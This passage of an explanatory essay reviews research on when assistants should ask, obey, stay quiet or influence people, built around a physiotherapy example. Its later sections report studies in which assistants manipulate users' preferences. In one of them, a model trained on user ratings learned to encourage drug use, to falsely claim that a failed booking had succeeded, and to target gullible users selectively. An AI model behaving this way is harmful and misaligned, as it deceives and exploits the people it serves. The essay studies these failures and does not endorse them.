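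| Ask | The person knows the answer and is willing to give it |
| Leave the person alone | The person would manage unaided, is right to stop, or is beyond help |

Changing a parameter is the riskiest of these, because the assistant must be right about both the fault and the person's wishes. Changing the task requires it to be right about less. If a therapist cuts the sessions from 30 minutes to 10, they become easier for both A and B, whether or not B had misjudged them. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* describes earlier work by Yu and Ho (2022), whose assistant could alter the rewards in a small grid or nudge the person's actions, within a limited budget. Both methods improved the performance of simulated people with biases.

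An assistant can also change when a reward arrives. Suppose the reward of 10 that A and B each get for finishing includes a bonus worth 2 from an insurer. If the insurer pays 1.5 of the bonus for today's session and the rest at the end, the total stays the same. But A now values pursuing the goal at 0.81 and quitting at 0.5, so A exercises today and then finishes unaided. B values pursuing the goal at −0.43 and quitting at 0.9, so B still stops. Paying earlier therefore helps A, who is short-sighted, without pushing B, who dislikes the sessions.

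Correcting a false belief has a similar advantage. An honest forecast gets B to continue if B expects the sessions to be more unpleasant than they are, and changes nothing if B is right about them. It also has no effect on A, who has no false belief.

Leaving the patient alone is risky even when the assistant is unsure, because if the patient is A and the assistant says nothing, the shoulder doesn't heal.

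### What a question is worth

Suppose the designer scores a healed shoulder as 10 and quitting as −10. The assistant can send a message with an exercise in imagining the future, which raises γ and subtracts 1 from the score, or a message that relieves the burden, which subtracts 2. When the person is three steps from the goal, the exercise works only for A, while relief works for both A and B. The assistant considers A and B equally likely.

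| Action | Patient A | Patient B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Imagination exercise | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Relieve the burden | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Ask, then choose | 9 | 8 | 8.5 |

If the assistant doesn't ask which patient it is dealing with, it should relieve the burden. A question that reveals the patient raises the average from 8 to 8.5, so asking is worth at most 0.5. The gain comes only from avoiding the message with the higher penalty when the patient is A. If the nuisance of answering is greater than 0.5, the assistant shouldn't ask.

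Now suppose that, if the person is B, they are equally likely to have misjudged the burden or judged it correctly. If they judged it correctly, they are right to stop, so letting them stop scores 0 and pushing them to go on scores −10, in addition to the 2 for the message.

Relief counts as pushing here because it makes only one session easier, but B decides as if every session will be easier. By B's own figures, one easier session followed by two ordinary ones is worth −0.14, while quitting is worth 0.9.

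| Action | A (1/2) | B, misjudged burden (1/4) | B, real burden (1/4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −10 | −10 | 0 | −7.5 |
| Imagination exercise | 9 | −11 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Relieve the burden | 8 | 8 | −12 | 3 |
| Ask, then choose | 9 | 8 | 0 | 6.5 |

If the assistant doesn't ask, relieving the burden is still its best action, but that now scores only 3. A question is now worth up to 3.5, seven times as much as before, because one possible answer is that the patient should stop. An assistant that considers only how to keep people going will therefore ask too little.

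The result depends on how bad the designer thinks it is to push someone. By B's own figures, the loss is only about 1, so a designer who scores pushing at −10 is treating it as a serious wrong in itself. If the designer scored it at −1 instead, the question would be worth 1.25.

Real answers are also less reliable than this. In the first example, the answer has to be right more than 95 per cent of the time to be worth anything, because relief works for both patients and the imagination exercise fails badly if the patient is B. In the second example, an answer that is right 80 per cent of the time is still worth about 2, if the errors fall equally on the other two possibilities. When such an answer suggests that B is right to stop, the best action is the imagination exercise, because it helps A if the answer was wrong and B can ignore it.

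Asking "Do you want your shoulder healed?" wouldn't help the assistant tell A from B, because both would say yes. Asking "Was the last session better or worse than you expected?" could show whether B has misjudged the burden of a session or really finds it burdensome, but only if B has been to one. If not, the assistant might have to suggest a single trial session and ask afterwards.

Even sincere answers can change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asked members of the public to decide who should receive a kidney in hypothetical cases, and followed their choices over several days. Some people's preferences changed, and their choices alone did not show why. The study suggests asking people for their reasons as well. If a patient wants to stop "because it hurts more than it did", the assistant can respond to the increased pain, which it could not infer from a bare "no".

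Few systems could do this calculation, because it requires a model of uncertainty about the person. An assistant that treats its best guess about the patient as certain will always calculate that no question is worth asking. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works and found that only 10 modelled any uncertainty about the person, mostly through broad traits, self-reports or how much the person relied on the AI.

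### When to follow orders

If the patient has given an instruction, such as "no exercises today", the assistant has to decide whether to follow it or to act on what it thinks the patient wants.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this choice with a simple model. At each step a person orders a robot to take one of several actions, and the robot either obeys or does something else. Each action has features, such as the length and difficulty of an exercise routine, and the person gives each feature a weight. Only the person knows the weights, but the robot can estimate them from the orders.

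If the person sometimes makes random mistakes, a robot that estimates the weights correctly can do better than one that always obeys. Suppose a patient has ordered short routines on 19 days and orders a long one on the twentieth. The long one is probably a slip, and a robot that has learned from the earlier orders can correct it. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that always obeying is best only if the person never makes mistakes.

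The robot can gain this advantage only by disobeying. As it learns, it obeys less and less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. It has more to gain from disobeying someone who makes many mistakes, but it also learns more slowly from that person's orders.

All this assumes that the robot has the right model. Milli and colleagues examined two ways in which it could be wrong.

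An error about how often the person makes mistakes can be harmless, as Skalse and Abate also found. It doesn't affect a robot that picks the weights under which the person's orders are most probable, but it does affect the theoretically best robot, which also uses its initial beliefs about the weights. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest that designers might prefer the simpler robot.

Leaving out something the person cares about is more dangerous than including something irrelevant. Suppose a patient keeps refusing evening sessions because they pick up a child at six, but the assistant's model includes only pain and progress. Evening sessions hurt less and bring more progress, so the assistant treats the refusals as mistakes and books the sessions anyway. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots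 that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than robots that always obeyed.

This is a difficulty for BMRL, because a model as small as a chainworld is more likely to leave out relevant facts, such as the child who needs collecting. A designer who keeps the model small for speed therefore has a reason to make the assistant more willing to accept a refusal.

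Milli and colleagues also give the robot a way to detect that its model is missing features. The robot begins by obeying a set number of orders, ten in their experiment. For each order, it works out which weights would best explain that order alone, then checks whether those weights make the order the best available action. If the model has the right features, they almost always do. If many orders fail the test, the robot concludes that its model is wrong and continues to obey. In the simulations, this helped the robots with missing features and did no harm to the others.

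The evening refusals would fail this test, since no weights on pain and progress can explain why someone turns down a session that is better on both. Patient A's refusals would pass, because A skips every day and a simple dislike of the exercises is enough to explain that. A robot that expected only random mistakes would wrongly conclude that A doesn't care about the shoulder, as the assistant did with patient E, and would obey A for that reason. A robot that assumed patients were short-sighted would be correct to overrule A, but it would also overrule B even if B was right to stop.

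### Keeping quiet

Simulations in *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) suggest that an assistant should sometimes hold back correct advice so that people will still listen when they need it.

In the model, a person makes a series of decisions in familiar and unfamiliar situations. Without advice, the person is always right in familiar situations and right 30 per cent of the time in unfamiliar ones. The advice is always correct, but the person follows it with a probability called engagement. Each piece of advice the person didn't need multiplies engagement by 0.7, so someone who starts by following all advice will follow about a third of it after three needless pieces. Engagement rises when advice prevents a mistake or when the person makes one.

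The assistant can't observe the person's engagement, so it estimates engagement from their decisions and plans ahead. In one run of 100 decisions, it kept quiet in familiar situations and the person got 91 per cent right, compared with 85 per cent with constant advice and 77 per cent with none. In a wider set of simulations with the same settings, the figures were 86.6, 83.6 and 65.1 per cent, so keeping quiet in familiar situations gained about 3 points over constant advice, while constant advice gained 18.5 points over none. When people were right 80 per cent of the time or less in familiar situations, the best plan was to advise constantly.

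Steyvers and Mayer have not tested the model on people. It assumes, for instance, that people can tell what they would have done without the advice. But if needless advice does wear people out, there is less reason for an assistant to err towards intervening. Moore and colleagues treated needless interventions as only an annoyance, but needless messages also cause failures if they lead a patient to ignore the app.

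The assistant's reward in this model is the number of correct decisions, and engagement matters only because it leads to them. If a designer rewarded engagement itself, the assistant would do best by never giving advice, because unneeded advice lowers engagement and mistakes raise it. Real apps differ from this model, but the example shows that a useful intermediate measure can be a bad target.

*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* is about which advice to give when an assistant can give only a little. If the assistant can choose only one of a player's chess moves, it should choose the move that is best given how the player will continue alone. The benefit of intervening is the value of the position after that move minus the value of letting the player choose this move too, assuming the player makes all later moves in both cases. The assistant should intervene where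 this benefit is largest.

A physiotherapist faces the same problem. Suppose a demanding routine heals 90 per cent of the patients who complete it, but only 30 per cent do, so it heals 27 per cent of those who start. If a gentler routine heals 70 per cent of those who complete it, and 80 per cent do, it heals 56 per cent of those who start.

The researchers trained a model of human play on 256 million positions from online games. In simulations with one intervention, moves chosen for weak players did over 2 per cent better than the moves of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. For very strong players the advantage was about 0.3 per cent. The advantage disappeared when the assistant stepped in often, because it chose moves as if players would continue alone. Stockfish's advice was better once the assistant chose more than about 5 per cent of the moves for the strongest players,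 or more than about half for the weakest.

Twenty club players then played 600 games, each starting just after a move chosen by one of the methods. Players rated below 2000 won significantly more often after the moves chosen with human play in mind than after Stockfish's moves, while the strongest players did equally well after both. These games are better evidence than a simulation, but the researchers picked positions where their model predicted a gain of at least 20 per cent. The chosen move had also already been played, so the players could not reject the advice or grow tired of it.

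### An assistant rewarded for changing people

BMRL assistants work by changing how a person weighs their options. If an assistant's reward depends on the person's satisfaction, the assistant may be able to get more reward by changing what satisfies them.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extend the MDP so that the person's reward function can change, including through the assistant's actions. In their example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant was rewarded in training for Alice's future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her health worries raises it more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

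The incentive can depend on how far ahead the assistant plans. In another example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one at −100. But seeing it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at 100. An assistant that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step will show him conspiracy theories if it plans at least three steps ahead. For a simple class of such problems, Carroll and colleagues prove that an assistant that plans far enough ahead will always influence the person if the average rating is higher afterwards.

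Planning fewer steps ahead doesn't reliably solve this. An assistant that looks only one step ahead may recommend clickbait, because it ignores the trust it will lose later. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare eight answers to the question of whose evaluation the assistant should maximise.

| Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
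| The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person's at the start | Ignores later changes of mind, however sensible |
| The person's as it would have developed without the assistant | Gives up on improving that development |
| The person's at each moment, if the assistant leaves its development unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| The person's now, with no planning ahead | Still allows clickbait, and makes the assistant less capable |
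| That of one version of the person, chosen by the designer | The designer may choose badly |
| Every version's, each of which must find the help at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

BMRL comes closest to using the person's initial evaluation. The assistant is rewarded when the patient reaches their stated goal, so it gains nothing by persuading them that a stiff shoulder is fine. But if the patient later makes a sensible decision that the shoulder is fine, this still counts as a failure. An app that learned from patients' star ratings would have the opposite problem, because it might learn to reassure patients instead of reminding them if that earned higher ratings.

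The last answer in the table treats the two kinds of help for patient A differently. At three steps from the goal, A with a γ of 0.5 prefers quitting. If a message raises γ to 0.7, A prefers finishing. The two versions of A disagree about the message, so the assistant isn't allowed to send it. But if the therapist reduces the burden to 0.3 at all three sessions, both versions prefer finishing, and the assistant is allowed to help. The rule is stricter than most people would want, since it would also stop an app from sending A a truthful reminder of why the exercises matter. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definition of the best behaviour will avoid all these problems, but they point out that people often help one another acceptably without one.

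In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model that had already had safety training, to earn high ratings from simulated users. In conversations about personal problems, the model learned to encourage drug use and other harmful behaviour when users wanted encouragement. It also learned to respond to a failed ticket booking by claiming that it had succeeded or by talking the user out of the trip.

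In a further experiment, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their descriptions included hints that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to recognise them and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else proper advice. A test on average users would probably miss this behaviour.

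The remedies were unreliable. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead. The users were simulated, so the experiment can't show how common such ratings are. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough. One reason they give for bad ratings is that people may approve of an answer before its harm appears. An app for people like patient A would collect many ratings of this kind.

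The more recent *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting both how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under a baseline. Under a limit on the total shift, an assistant could send patient A the one message A needs, but might have to stop halfway with a patient who needs twenty. The baseline is hard to choose because nobody can observe how the patient would have developed without the app, and because culture and upbringing affect what counts as normal development.

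*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers whole populations, whose members differ and influence one another, rather than one person. It also cites Kanwal and Tran (2026), who argue that alignment research should focus on how AI systems affect the values people form over the long term. The stakes are lower for a therapy app, but one used by millions of patients could still change how much effort people consider normal.

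### What developers ask of general assistants

Many people who want help with their exercises will ask a general chatbot, and the rules set by its developer will affect which of the five responses they get.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, 2026). *Claude’s Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, tells Claude to consider people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone chooses something legal but risky, Claude may express concern but should accept that the decision is theirs. It should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but no more often than necessary.

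The constitution also limits how Claude may change people's minds. Claude may share evidence, give reasons and make emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. It could therefore ask patient A to picture a realistic recovery, but not an exaggerated one. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. A patient who wants daily reminders can therefore have them, while one who wants to learn to manage alone should get help with that.

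This favours three of the five responses, with the assistant correcting beliefs and asking, then leaving the decision to the patient. Claude should volunteer information if it reasonably concludes that the person would want it, so it might tell B, without being asked, that many patients find the sessions easier after a week, if that is true.

OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. The models should follow a chain of command, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. One reason OpenAI gives is respect for human autonomy, since a model that judged which instructions were good for society would put the company in charge of morality. OpenAI also commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue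 or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user.

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which presented the first draft, told models to ask when a request was very unclear, and to inform people without trying to change their minds. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, on the February 2025 version, describes a larger role for the model, which works to understand the user's goals, clarifies assumptions and gives critical feedback, but doesn't steer the user to suit an agenda of its own. These rules also favour asking and informing, and give less support to raising a patient's γ unless the patient or the developer of a therapy app has asked for that.

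The two companies' guidelines differ most when a patient hasn't asked for advice. Claude is instructed to care about long-term wellbeing, which gives it a reason to bring up the skipped exercises. OpenAI's rules put more weight on what the user is trying to do, so its models would have less reason to mention them if the patient had only asked for help with a calendar. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended, so the response a patient gets may not follow these guidelines.

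Neither approach clearly settles Alice's case. Suppose a patient writes in January, "Don't let me skip my exercises", and in March, "Stop reminding me". Anthropic's idea of reliance that people endorse on reflection may support the January request, while respect for the patient's decisions supports the March request. Ranking instructions by who gave them doesn't help, because the patient gave both. A designer could ask the patient in January whether any later request to stop should take effect only after a day. A patient who is tempted to skip one session would then still get that evening's reminder, and a patient who has really changed their mind would stop getting reminders by the next day.
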